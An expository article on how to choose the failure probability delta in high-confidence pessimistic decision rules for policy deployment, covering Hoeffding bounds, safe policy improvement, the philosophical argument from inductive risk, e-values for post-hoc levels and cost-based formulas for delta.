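# Choosing the failure probability delta in high-confidence pessimistic decision rules

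## What delta promises and what it leaves out

A pessimistic decision rule chooses between options whose exact values are unknown. It ranks or accepts each option by a lower confidence bound instead of by its estimated value. The bound is computed from data, and it exceeds the option's true value in at most a fraction δ (delta) of the datasets that chance could have produced. This δ is called the failure probability, and statisticians often write it as alpha. Someone must set δ before the rule can run.

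Much of the work on such rules comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. The options there are policies, which are ways of acting in each situation, such as a program that picks an advertisement for each visitor to a website or a language model that answers each prompt. Usually one policy is already in use, and it serves as the baseline, the option that stays in place if no other policy passes.

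Choosing the option with the best estimate can favor options with little data. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) gives an example in which every action is worth exactly zero, and the data contain hundreds of trials of most actions but only one trial of a certain action. The averages for the well-tried actions will be near zero, while the result of the single trial can be far from it. Picking the highest average therefore tends to pick the action with the least evidence behind it. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but selecting the highest introduces bias. The paper's remedy is to subtract from each estimate a penalty that is larger where there are fewer data, then choose the action with the highest result. With probability at least 1 − ξ, the penalty must be at least as large as the estimation error for all estimates simultaneously, where ξ is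 the paper's symbol for the failure probability, which the user sets.

### The guarantee

A candidate policy has true value μ and lower confidence bound L, and the baseline has value b. The rule accepts the candidate if L ≥ b. If the candidate is worse than the baseline, then μ < b, so the rule accepts it only if L ≥ b > μ. The bound then exceeds the true value, a failure that has probability at most δ. So the rule accepts a worse candidate with probability at most δ.

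The probability in the proof refers to datasets. If someone could collect the data afresh many times and apply the rule each time to the same inferior policy, the rule would accept that policy in at most a fraction δ of the repetitions. So δ limits selection failures, in which the rule accepts an option worse than the baseline because the data were misleading.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the same argument to language models, with the direction reversed because it bounds a harm from above. The user sets a harm threshold and δ, and the algorithm returns a newly trained model only if an upper bound on its average harmfulness stays within the threshold. In the paper's 30 trials with δ = 0.1, the algorithm returned no unsafe model. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the test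 had no bad candidate to reject, and the result is consistent with the guarantee but barely tests it.

The guarantee is also one-sided, since a rule that always keeps the baseline satisfies it for any δ without ever improving on the baseline. For this reason, *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) reports both a "mistake rate" (how often a method returns a policy worse than the baseline) and how often the method returns a strictly better one.

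δ accounts only for random sampling error. If the data come from conditions that differ from those in which the policy will run, a smaller δ does not help. Chittepu and colleagues assume that the mix of prompts stays the same after deployment, but they note that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain more generally, in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, that stated error rates hold only if every assumption behind them holds, including assumptions about how the analysts behaved. One such assumption is that the analysts fixed the cut-off before they saw the data.

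### A bound that can be worked by hand

The simplest lower confidence bound for this purpose rests on an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. It needs independent outcomes that all lie between 0 and 1, and nothing else about their distribution. Let there be n outcomes X with true mean μ, and let m be their average. For any positive s and t, the event m − μ ≥ t is the same event as exp(s·Σ(X − μ)) ≥ exp(snt). A non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its expected value divided by that level (Markov's inequality), and independence turns the expected value of the exponential into a product of n factors. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most exp(s²/8) when the outcomes span an interval of length 1. Together these steps give

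$$P(m-\mu \ge t)\;\le\; \exp\!\left(\frac{ns^2}{8}-snt\right).$$

The right-hand side is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t yields the margin to subtract from the average:

$$L \;=\; m-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For example, a new policy might have produced 2,000 independent outcomes, each scored between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.64. If the baseline's true mean is known to be 0.60, the new policy looks better by 0.04, but whether it passes depends on the margin.

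| δ | Margin | Lower bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.027 | 0.613 | deploy |
| 0.01 | 0.034 | 0.606 | deploy |
| 0.001 | 0.042 | 0.598 | keep the baseline |

The decision changes when the margin is exactly 0.04, which happens at δ = exp(−2 × 2,000 × 0.04²) = exp(−6.4), or about 0.0017. With the same 2,000 outcomes, the rule deploys the new policy if δ is above that value and keeps the old one if δ is below it, so the decision depends on a value judgment about where to set δ.

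The margin grows slowly as δ shrinks. Going from 0.05 to 0.001 makes the permitted failure probability fifty times smaller but the margin only about one and a half times larger. The margin also depends on the type of bound. Hoeffding's inequality gives a wide margin because it has to hold for every distribution between 0 and 1. If every outcome in the example is either 0 or 1, a bound based on Student's t-test, which treats the sample average as normally distributed, moves the changeover to roughly δ = 0.0001, so the new policy passes even at 0.001. Readers therefore need to know both δ and the method used to compute the bound to tell how strict the rule is.

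The example also assumes that the baseline's value is known. Often it is only another estimate, and then it is cleaner to bound the difference in value between the two policies and check whether the lower bound is above zero. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) does this for a common way of running language models, in which the model drafts N answers and a scoring function picks one. The rule moves away from N = 1 only when the lower bound on the improvement is positive. Its no-harm guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it holds in the limit of large samples, whereas Hoeffding's bound holds at any sample size.

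### High Confidence Policy Improvement

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) introduced the algorithm that gave this design its usual form in reinforcement learning. The algorithm takes records of past runs under old policies and either proposes a new policy or returns "No Solution Found". The user supplies two numbers, a performance floor (written ρ−) and δ. The algorithm ensures that the probability of returning a policy whose true performance is below the floor is at most δ. The mathematics doesn't determine either number. Thomas and his colleagues write that the two together express "how much risk is reasonable for the application at hand".

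The algorithm first searches about a fifth of the records for one promising candidate policy. It then computes that candidate's lower confidence bound on the remaining four fifths and returns the candidate only if the bound reaches the floor. The data are split because searching through many policies and testing them on the same records would find some that pass by luck. Even with two policies, the chance of an error can reach 2δ. Since the candidate has never run, the algorithm reweights each recorded run by how much more or less likely the candidate would have been to take the same actions than the policy that produced the run.

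Thomas and colleagues tried three kinds of bound: a concentration inequality related to Hoeffding's, which introduces no false assumptions; the t-test; and the bootstrap, which estimates the spread of an average by resampling the data. They call the algorithm "safe" with the concentration inequality but only "semi-safe" with the other two, which rely on approximations. In a simulation, they drew samples from a skewed distribution 100,000 times and computed each bound at δ = 0.05. The concentration inequality never failed. The t-test's failure rate started low and rose towards 5% with larger samples, while the bootstrap's stayed around 5% throughout. Thomas repeated the simulation with a million trials in his dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), and the bootstrap's failure rate came out slightly above 5%. The actual failure rate may therefore be far below δ with an exact bound,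 and may exceed δ with an approximate one.

This caution requires more data. On Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, the version with the concentration inequality could improve on the initial policy with 900 recorded runs but left it unchanged with 50. In all the experiments, Thomas and colleagues set δ to 0.05 and the floor to an estimate of the initial policy's performance. Wrong acceptances were rarer than δ allowed, with none on a small grid-navigation problem or on advertising data from a large company, and under 0.6% on Mountain Car. The guarantee holds relative to the estimated floor, which may differ from the initial policy's true performance.

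### Datasets, beliefs and single uses

δ is a probability over datasets, fixed before anyone looks at the data. People often take it for the probability that the policy they have just accepted is bad. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, show how far apart the two can be. Draw two observations from a continuous population. If the first is larger, report the entire number line as the interval for the mean; otherwise report an empty interval. This procedure contains the true mean half the time, so it is a perfectly valid 50% procedure. Yet once the two observations are in, anyone can tell for certain whether the interval contains the mean. Jerzy Neyman, who devised confidence intervals, asked in 1937 whether the stated probability applies to a particular interval after the sample is drawn, and answered "obviously in the negative".

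The gap between δ and the probability that an accepted policy is bad matters outside contrived cases. A company might test 1,000 candidate policies over the years, each on its own data with δ = 0.05, when 900 of them are slightly worse than the baseline. If the bounds fail as often as δ permits, about 45 of the 900 will pass. If half of the 100 better policies also pass, the company will deploy 95 policies, and 47% of them will be worse than what they replaced, even though every guarantee held. Calculating the probability that an accepted policy is bad requires knowing or assuming how common bad candidates were and how often good ones pass, in addition to δ.

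The 0.0017 in the running example is an upper limit on how often a policy no better than the baseline would produce an average of 0.64 or more. It is not the probability that the new policy is worse than the baseline.

This misreading is very common. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found widespread errors of this kind in every group, including statisticians and people who teach research methods. Thomas and colleagues, though careful, invite the misreading by applying the word "safe" to single policies as well as to algorithms. They describe calling a policy safe as a statement about "our belief concerning that policy given the observed data". Their proof supports only the claim about the algorithm, because a belief about one policy also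 needs a prior. Neyman held that a confidence procedure is a guide to action and does not justify any belief. That view suits a decision rule well enough, provided nobody later quotes 1 − δ as the probability that the deployed policy is safe.

δ can also be confused with the per-use failure rate, the probability that an accepted policy causes harm on a single use. Suppose the outcomes in the running example are successes and failures, and the new policy's true mean is 0.613. The policy then fails on almost 39% of its uses, whether the user chose δ = 0.05 or δ = 0.001, because δ affects only whether the policy gets deployed. Similarly, Chittepu and colleagues constrained the average harmfulness of their language models, and the model they used to score harm still classed between 1 and 3% of the responses as unsafe.

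A bound can address the per-use rate only if it is designed to. In UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics*, a tutorial on algorithms of this family, the user labels each outcome as undesirable or not and chooses a tolerable rate p. The probability that the algorithm returns a solution whose rate of undesirable outcomes exceeds p is then at most δ. *SMC-ES* (2026), a method for designing control policies, also separates the rate from δ. It defines a solution as a policy for which, with confidence at least 1 − δ, the probability of meeting a scenario in which the policy breaks a safety constraint or misses its guaranteed reward is at most ε. If none of the 2,000 outcomes in the running example had been harmful, Hoeffding's margin at δ = 0.05 would support a harm rate of at most 2.7% per use. Sharper bounds for rare events would support a lower maximum, but it would still be a rate with a separate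 δ.

A tolerance written as α is easy to mistake for δ. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) let the user set an α that caps the expected loss rather than the probability of failure. The expectation averages over both the possible calibration datasets and what happens next. In one experiment they set α to 0.4, which meant that up to 40% of actions, on average, could violate the constraint. As they point out, a cap on the average and a high-probability guarantee are different promises, and neither is stronger in every respect. The average can stay under its cap even if some datasets lead to a policy that exceeds it, while a guarantee with a δ limits how often that happens.

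Finally, δ does not reflect how large the loss is when a failure happens. A policy that falls just short of the baseline and one that ruins its owner each count as one selection failure. To examine bad errors specifically, Thomas had to plot a separate "severe error rate."

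## Why the data cannot choose delta

Two analysts who have the same 2,000 outcomes and use the same bound will agree that the decision in the running example changes at δ = 0.0017, but they can still disagree about whether to deploy. More outcomes would move the changeover value but would not determine which side of it δ should be on. Since about 1950, philosophers of science have argued about a general form of this problem, which they call inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence.

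### Rudner's argument

The best-known version takes up six pages. The philosopher Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, set out to show that value judgments are part of scientific method itself ("qua" means "in the role of"). He found the usual arguments for this too weak. They pointed out that someone has to decide to do science at all, that scientists choose which problems to study, and that scientists are human and have biases. Opponents could reply that such choices come before the research, or spoil it, and so do not belong to the method. Rudner's own argument starts from something that happens inside the method:

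1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgments.

He compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective. People would demand much more confidence about the drug. He also wonders what probability the Manhattan Project scientists demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, why they thought that figure high enough, and whether they ever put the question to themselves in that form.

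Rudner says that in statistical tests the value judgment occurs in the choice of a confidence level, which amounts to choosing δ. He quotes a textbook on the customary levels of 5%, 1% and 0.3%: "There is nothing sacred about these three values". He adds that someone who uses the 5% level will be wrong one time in twenty. This is a slip, because the limit covers only cases in which the hypothesis under test is true, but it does not affect his argument. The argument also does not depend on how scientists behave. Rudner allows that many of them never notice making such a judgment, and he thinks that this leaves part of their method out of control.

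### Objections to the argument

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects the first premise. He argues that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The hypothesis does not specify who will receive the vaccine. A doctor about to inoculate a child needs more confidence in it than a vet about to inoculate a pet monkey, so a scientist who accepts or rejects it once and for all will serve one of them badly. Applying the doctor's standard to everyone does not help, because it is wrong for the vet. If the scientist instead gives both of them the same probability, each can act on it according to what is at stake. The difficulty is worse for scientific laws, which bear on countless decisions with different consequences.

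Rudner anticipated this objection. He wrote that determining that a hypothesis has probability p means accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is p, so the value judgment returns. Jeffrey answered that it is no more a scientist's job to accept hypotheses about probabilities than to accept any others. He admitted that his own view had serious problems. It needs a satisfactory theory of how far evidence supports a hypothesis, and it does not look much like familiar science, since textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability. He conceded that these problems might be fatal to his view but maintained that they could not save Rudner's.

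Heather Douglas, who revived the argument from inductive risk in 2000, thinks Jeffrey's answer starts an endless regress, in which every probability needs a further probability that it is correct. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, side with those who reply that the regress soon ends in practice. The probability that researchers give a hypothesis depends on assumptions about how the measurements vary, and those assumptions depend on how the researchers drew and assigned their samples. In a well-run study, they can put fairly tight limits on the error at each step and then stop. Someone still has to judge that it is reasonable to stop there, but that judgment need not depend on how bad a mistake would be.

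Scientists can also give conditional advice. A seismologist who puts the chance of a major earthquake at 5% can tell residents to leave if being at home during one would be at least twenty times as bad as leaving when none comes. The residents then judge how bad each outcome would be.

Isaac Levi, in papers from 1960 and 1962, agreed that scientists accept hypotheses but objected that deciding what to believe is different from deciding how to act. As Uygun Tunç and Tunç report his analysis, Rudner needs the unstated premise that accepting a hypothesis as true is the same as choosing to act on it for some particular purpose. Researchers who only want the truth can reject a hypothesis when the data are strong, suspend judgment when they are not, and leave the action to others. The error rate they tolerate then shows how cautious they are about believing falsehoods. Even on this account, the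 data do not determine the rate. Levi treated it as the investigator's choice and denied only that the choice has to be an ethical one.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç go further and argue that social values should play no part in setting evidential thresholds in science. They see scientific reasons for the thresholds that fields use. For instance, particle physicists demand far stronger evidence than psychologists do because the two fields differ in typical sample size and in how many of the hypotheses they test are likely to be true. Shared thresholds also let researchers compare and combine studies. If values are allowed to move a threshold, it is also hard to say how far. A high enough tolerance for false positives will support almost any claim, and they cite a demonstration in which listening to a Beatles song appeared to make people younger.

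These are good reasons against letting each researcher choose their own threshold, but they do not quite show that science can set the threshold on its own. Uygun Tunç and Tunç concede that nobody can justify one exact cut-off over nearby values, but argue that a field can get close to the value that best balances discovery against accuracy. Which value is best depends on how many missed discoveries are as bad as one false discovery, and that cannot be determined from the data.

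Dressel takes a middle position in *Inductive risk*. He imagines an ideal scientist who always makes the choice with the highest expected value, and concludes that this scientist does not have to use ethical values, since purely scientific ones would do, but sometimes should. In his account, the argument from inductive risk applies to choices that the evidence leaves open, that the scientist cannot avoid, and that could affect things people care about outside science.

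### A rule whose output is an action

Much of this dispute is about whether scientists can avoid accepting hypotheses. Users of a pessimistic decision rule cannot avoid a choice, because the rule either adopts a new policy or keeps the old one, and keeping the old one also has consequences. When those consequences will affect people and the data leave doubt about which policy is better, all three of Dressel's conditions hold.

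Levi's distinction therefore does not exempt δ from value judgments, since he agreed that decisions about how to act involve values. Uygun Tunç and Tunç similarly separate the error rate that makes a result count as evidence from the amount of evidence that is enough to pursue a practical aim. They say policy-makers may reasonably act on weak evidence, or refuse to act on evidence that satisfies researchers. The δ in a deployment rule sets how much evidence is enough to act, so even if their case against values in science is entirely right, it does not refute Rudner's point as applied to δ.

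Jeffrey's objection has more force here, because it suggests a sensible division of labor. The analyst can report how the lower bound changes with δ, or simply report the changeover value of 0.0017, and leave the choice of δ to whoever answers for the deployment. How the bound depends on δ is a statistical fact that anyone can check. Which δ to use is not a fact of that kind. (Who has the authority to choose it is a separate matter.)

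Jeffrey would probably not be content with this. The decision method he describes has no δ. It uses the probability that the new policy is worse than the baseline, and how good or bad each result would be, to find the action with the higher expected value. That probability requires a prior, so 0.0017 cannot be used in its place. The method also requires a number for how good or bad each result is, and someone who adopts it makes the value judgment when choosing those numbers instead of when choosing δ.

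Value judgments can also affect the data before anyone applies δ. Douglas's main example is a set of experiments on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists had to decide whether borderline tissue samples showed cancer, and consistently deciding one way would have shifted the result before anyone ran a statistical test. The same can happen with a language model when someone decides which doubtful responses count as harmful. If the labels are lenient, the measured harm will be too low, and a strict δ will not correct it.

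### Delta as an attitude to risk

Some economists openly treat the level as a preference. Manganelli (2019), in *Deciding with Judgment*, starts with a person who has already reached a tentative decision without formal statistics, such as an investor who plans to keep all her wealth in cash. She asks an econometrician whether to put some of it into a stock index, and he tests whether a tiny move away from cash would help. If the data do not show that it would, she keeps to her plan. If they do, he tests another tiny move from the new position, and continues until a test fails. In that case she ends up at the edge of the confidence interval nearest to her original plan. Manganelli proves that the result is worse than the plan with probability at most δ, which he writes as α and calls the confidence level.

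In the simplest version of the model, the best position is an unknown number, the investor's plan is 0, and the data give an estimate of the best position with a standard error of 1. Suppose the estimate is 2.5. With δ = 0.05 the interval extends 1.96 either side of the estimate, so the investor moves to 0.54. With δ = 0.01 it extends 2.58 either side and includes 0, so she stays where she is. With δ = 1 the interval shrinks to a point and she moves to 2.5, while with δ = 0 it covers the whole number line and she stays at 0 whatever the data. The estimate is the same each time, and only her willingness to risk doing worse than her plan has changed. For this reason Manganelli calls the level a "coefficient of statistical risk aversion", and he proposes an experiment with urns to measure a person's coefficient.

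The name fits because it treats δ as a feature of the decision maker, like a taste for safe investments. But it can mislead, because a smaller coefficient means more aversion, and because the coefficient covers only the chance of doing worse than the plan, whereas risk aversion in economics usually also concerns the size of the possible losses. In the model, caution can also keep the investor from moving away from the plan when that would help, since her guaranteed chance of moving is then only δ. The actual chance may be much higher, depending on how large the benefit is and how much data she has.

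### Choosing delta after seeing the data

The guarantee is for a procedure that fixes δ in advance. Choosing δ after seeing the data is a different procedure, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to it, even if δ is a preference.

Suppose a team fixes δ at 0.001 and the rule keeps the baseline, but the team deploys the new policy anyway because it would pass at 0.002, which sounds almost as strict. If the team would have made the same exception for any value up to 0.05, its limit on selection failures was 0.05 from the start. A more tempting mistake is to fix δ at 0.05, see the policy pass easily, and announce that it was deployed at δ = 0.0017, when the limit is still 0.05. Every dataset with an average above 0.60 has a changeover value below 1, and a policy whose true mean is just under 0.60 will produce such a dataset almost half the time. A rule that sets δ to the changeover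 value would therefore deploy this inferior policy almost half the time.

Statisticians call the changeover value a p-value, and Koning (2025), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, offers a way to measure what goes wrong when people use it as a level. Let R be 1 if the rule accepts the candidate and 0 if it keeps the baseline. In the language of testing, R = 1 means rejecting the hypothesis that the candidate is no better than the baseline. Let δ̂ be the level that the analyst ends up using, which may depend on the data. Koning's condition is that, whenever the candidate is in fact no better than the baseline,

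$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R}{\hat\delta}\right]\le 1.$$

If the analyst fixes δ in advance, the left-hand side is the probability of acceptance divided by δ, and the condition is the ordinary guarantee. An analyst might instead claim the 0.01 level if the candidate passes there and the 0.05 level if it passes only there. If the candidate is exactly as good as the baseline and the bound fails exactly as often as δ permits, the candidate passes at 0.01 in 1% of datasets and at 0.05 but not 0.01 in another 4%. The left-hand side is then 0.01/0.01 + 0.04/0.05 = 1.8, almost twice what the condition allows. It rises to 2.7 if 0.001 is also available, and it is infinite if the analyst always claims the p-value itself.

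Dividing by the level makes sense once losses are considered. In *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, Grünwald (2024) has the decision-maker set a limit ℓ on the expected loss from acting on a false finding. If a mistaken action would cause a loss of L, the decision-maker should take it only at level ℓ/L, so actions with larger potential losses need stricter levels. In his example, health officials can vaccinate everyone over 60, everyone over 40, or the whole population. If the vaccine does not work well enough, the losses are 20ℓ, 100ℓ and 500ℓ, which correspond to levels of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002. In that case, officials who see the p-value and then take the most drastic action it seems to permit have an expected loss of 0.04 × 20ℓ + 0.008 × 100ℓ + 0.002 × 500ℓ = 2.6ℓ. With more actions to choose from, the expected loss can grow without bound.

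People can have honest reasons for wanting to choose delta after seeing the data. Grünwald describes a company that finds two fifteen-year-old studies of a medication. Each study fixed its significance level at 0.05 and obtained a p-value below 0.01. The medication was too expensive to make then, but production is now much cheaper, and the company would go ahead on evidence at the 0.01 level. The published p-values give the company no guarantee about this new decision.

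### How e-values allow a late choice

The textbook *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines an e-value as a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Here the hypothesis is that the candidate is no better than the baseline, so a large e-value is evidence that the candidate is better. The rule accepts the candidate at level δ if the e-value S is at least 1/δ. By Markov's inequality, the rule accepts a candidate that is no better than the baseline with probability at most δ.

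Unlike in an ordinary test, the analyst may look at the data before choosing the level. To see why, suppose first that the rule accepts the candidate. Then S is at least 1/δ̂, so R/δ̂ is at most S. If the rule does not accept, R/δ̂ is zero, which is also at most S. The expected value of R/δ̂ is therefore at most that of S, which is at most 1, however the analyst chose δ̂. Ramdas and Wang also prove a converse, that any family of tests that meets the condition accepts no more often than a family built from some e-value. Koning states the result in terms of p-values, which remain valid when the level is chosen after seeing the data if and only if their reciprocals are e-values.

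The condition limits the expected e-value to 1. An ordinary test at 0.05 reaches that limit using one level, since its e-value is 20 in the 5% of datasets where a candidate equal to the baseline passes and 0 in all the others. An analyst who wants both 0.05 and 0.01 to be available has to divide the same total between them. For example, the e-value could be 100 in 0.4% of datasets and 20 in another 3%, which gives an expected value of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. When the analyst with ordinary bounds claimed whichever level fitted, those shares were 1% and 4%, and the total was 1.8. The e-value lets the analyst choose the level after seeing the data, but the candidate needs stronger evidence to pass at either level.

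The proof of Hoeffding's inequality already contains an e-value for the running example:

$$S=\exp\left(s\sum (X-0.60)-\frac{ns^2}{8}\right).$$

S has an expected value of at most 1 for any positive s the analyst fixes in advance, provided the new policy's true mean is 0.60 or less. A good choice for s is four times the improvement she expects. Suppose she expected 0.03 and fixed s at 0.12. The 2,000 outcomes total 80 more than they would at an average of 0.60, so S = exp(0.12 × 80 − 2,000 × 0.12²/8) = exp(6), or about 403. She can now deploy at any level down to 1/403, or about 0.0025, even if she chooses the level after seeing the data. If she had expected 0.04 and fixed s at 0.16, S would be about 602 and the smallest available level would be the familiar 0.0017. But if she sets s to 0.16 because she has seen that the average is 0.64, S is no longer an e-value and the guarantee no longer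 holds.

### What a late choice costs

The price is a wider margin. In the running example it is small:

| δ | Margin if the analyst fixes δ in advance | Margin if she chooses δ afterwards (s = 0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0274 | 0.0275 |
| 0.01 | 0.0339 | 0.0342 |
| 0.001 | 0.0416 | 0.0438 |

The two columns are close because Hoeffding's bound comes from Markov's inequality, so an analyst who uses it has already accepted most of the loss in precision. The additional loss is greater for people who would otherwise use a sharper bound. For the mean of normally distributed data, Grünwald finds that an interval based on e-values is about 1.4 times as wide as the standard one at the 5% level. Making it as narrow as the standard interval would take nearly twice as many observations.

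E-values compare even less well with p-values when data are scarce. Koning considers a single normal observation with a standard deviation of 1 and asks whether its mean is 0 or 1. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the mean is 1 than if it is 0. The best ordinary test at 0.05 rejects a mean of 0 once this ratio reaches about 3.14, while the test that uses the ratio as an e-value rejects only once it reaches 20. If the mean is 1, the ordinary test detects this about 26% of the time and the e-value test less than 1% of the time. E-value methods are also less developed. Researchers have worked on p-values since the 1930s but began systematic work on e-values only in 2019, and in 2024 Grünwald still listed common regression models for which no efficient e-value existed.

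The guarantee holds only on average over all the levels that the analyst might have claimed. Koning showed that no useful test can keep the error rate within each claimed level separately. Like an ordinary δ, the guarantee also does not limit the share of accepted candidates that are worse than the baseline.

Finally, even with e-values, the decision-maker must choose how much risk is acceptable without using the data. In Grünwald's scheme, the level can depend on stakes that become clear only after the study, but the limit ℓ on expected loss cannot depend on the data. He suggests setting ℓ to the loss from doing nothing when one should have acted.

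## Working out delta from the costs of the two errors

A pessimistic rule can go wrong by adopting an option that is worse than the baseline or by turning down one that is better. Someone who can say how bad each mistake would be can calculate the failure probability δ instead of picking a customary value. There are several ways to do this, which need different inputs, and some produce a number that must then be converted to δ.

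### Two possible outcomes

Suppose that a new policy is either good or bad. Compared with keeping the baseline, adopting it gains B if it is good and loses C if it is bad. If q is the probability that it is bad, adopting it has an expected value of (1 − q)B − qC. This is zero or more when

$$q \le \frac{B}{B+C}.$$

The limit is one half if the loss would be as large as the gain, and 0.001 if the loss would be 999 times the gain.

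It is tempting to use this limit as δ, but q is the probability that this policy is bad given the data (a posterior probability), while δ limits how often the rule accepts a policy that is bad. Converting one into the other takes two more numbers: the share π of candidates that are bad, and the probability w that the rule accepts a good one. If the bounds fail as often as δ permits, bad and good policies among those accepted are in the ratio πδ to (1 − π)w. That ratio must be no more than B to C, so

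$$\delta \le \frac{B}{C}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot w.$$

For the company described earlier, 90% of candidates were slightly worse than the baseline and half of the better ones passed. If gains and losses are equally large, the formula gives δ = 1 × 1/9 × 0.5, or about 0.056, so the company's 0.05 was just strict enough. If a loss is 999 times as large as a gain, the formula gives about 0.00006, which is 18 times stricter than the simple limit B/(B + C) = 0.001. For large losses, that limit is about right as a value of δ only if good and bad candidates are equally common and the rule accepts nearly every good one.

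A smaller δ also lowers w, so the two have to be worked out together. The formula controls the average over all accepted policies, but a policy that barely passes is more likely to be bad than the average one. Someone with a full prior can avoid both problems with the method Jeffrey favored, which is to calculate q from the data and compare it directly with B/(B + C).

### A likelihood ratio for safety tests

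The same cost rule appears in Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, which deals with tests in which people try to get harmful output from an AI model. Kaur's loss ratio L is the cost of deploying an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. The prior odds O are the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. The likelihood ratio Λ is the probability of the test result if the model is unsafe, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. After the test the odds are OΛ, and deployment has the lower expected cost when these are at most 1/L. The result must therefore satisfy

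$$\Lambda \le \frac{1}{L\,O}.$$

A regulator who thinks an unsafe deployment is 100 times as costly as a delay, and who starts from even odds, needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less to deploy. With the same costs but prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the limit is 10, and the regulator would deploy the model without any test. Because a sufficiently confident prior can remove the need for evidence, there is good reason to follow Kaur's recommendation that laboratories publish both L and O with their results.

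This limit also differs from δ. In one of Kaur's cases, an unsafe model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.5% of the time, and the ratio reaches 0.01 after 915 harmless answers in a row. An unsafe model would produce such a run with probability 0.99^915, or about 0.0001, so a rule that deploys only after such a run has a failure probability about a hundredth of the 0.01 in the formula. The rule would also reject about 99% of acceptable models, because an acceptable model would produce the run about 1% of the time.

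### A tolerated increase in expected loss

*Certified Decisions* (Andrews and Chen, 2025) gives a formula for δ that needs no prior. In its setting, a decision-maker can either take a default action with a known loss c or follow an analyst's recommendation. All losses lie between 0 and 1. The analyst supplies a certificate, which is an upper bound on the loss of the recommended action that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The decision-maker follows the recommendation only if the certificate is at most c.

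When the certificate holds, she loses at most c whichever action she takes. When it fails, she may lose as much as 1, which is 1 − c more than the default. Since it fails with probability at most δ, her expected loss is at most c + δ(1 − c). If she will tolerate an increase of t over the default, she can therefore set

$$\delta=\frac{t}{1-c}.$$

In the running example, the baseline's mean is 0.60, so its loss is 0.40. A tolerated increase in loss of 0.01 gives δ = 0.01/0.6, or about 0.017, and the rule deploys the new policy. A tolerated increase of 0.0005 gives a δ of about 0.0008, and the rule keeps the baseline. The decision changes at a tolerance of almost exactly 0.001.

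The formula is simple because it uses the worst case for everything except the certificate's failure probability, which can make it very cautious. At δ = 0.05, it allows for an increase of 0.03 in the running example. But with 2,000 outcomes and Hoeffding's bound, a policy much worse than the baseline almost never passes, and a slightly worse one does little harm. A policy whose mean is d below the baseline passes with probability at most exp(−4,000 × (0.0274 + d)²), so its expected harm is at most d times this, which never exceeds about 0.00008. Someone who knows how the analyst computed the bound can therefore justify a much larger δ than the formula gives. The formula suits someone who knows only that the certificate is valid, and it requires losses to have a maximum.

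Andrews and Chen suggest that, when losses are in money, the analyst can back up that validity by selling insurance that pays 1 if the loss exceeds the certificate. The premium is δ, and the decision-maker can buy as much as she likes before seeing the data. The analyst does not lose money on average if the certificate is valid, but the buyer profits if it fails more often than promised.

### Setting delta to 1/N

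Proofs in learning theory sometimes set δ to 1/N, where N is the number of records in the data. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) do this in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* for a rule that chooses among A actions with rewards between 0 and 1. They assume that the best action makes up at least 1/K of the data on average. Their rule works like that of Jin and colleagues, with a penalty based on Hoeffding's inequality.

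Two things can go wrong in their proof, each with probability at most δ. A bound can fail for some action, or the best action can turn up less than half as often as expected. If neither happens, the chosen action falls short of the best one by at most the first term below. If either does, the shortfall is still at most 1, because rewards are between 0 and 1. Hence

$$\text{expected shortfall}\;\le\;2\sqrt{\frac{K\ln(2A/\delta)}{N}}+2\delta.$$

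With 10,000 records, ten actions and a best action that makes up half of the data, the two terms are as follows.

| δ | First term | Second term (2δ) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.169 |
| 0.01 | 0.078 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| 0.002 | 0.086 | 0.004 | 0.090 |
| 0.0001 (1/N) | 0.099 | 0.0002 | 0.099 |

Setting δ to 1/N makes the second term negligible and increases the first only moderately, because the first depends on δ through a logarithm. This is enough for the proof, but the bound here is lowest at a δ of about 0.002, not at 1/N. The minimizing δ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so 1/N becomes stricter than necessary as the data grow.

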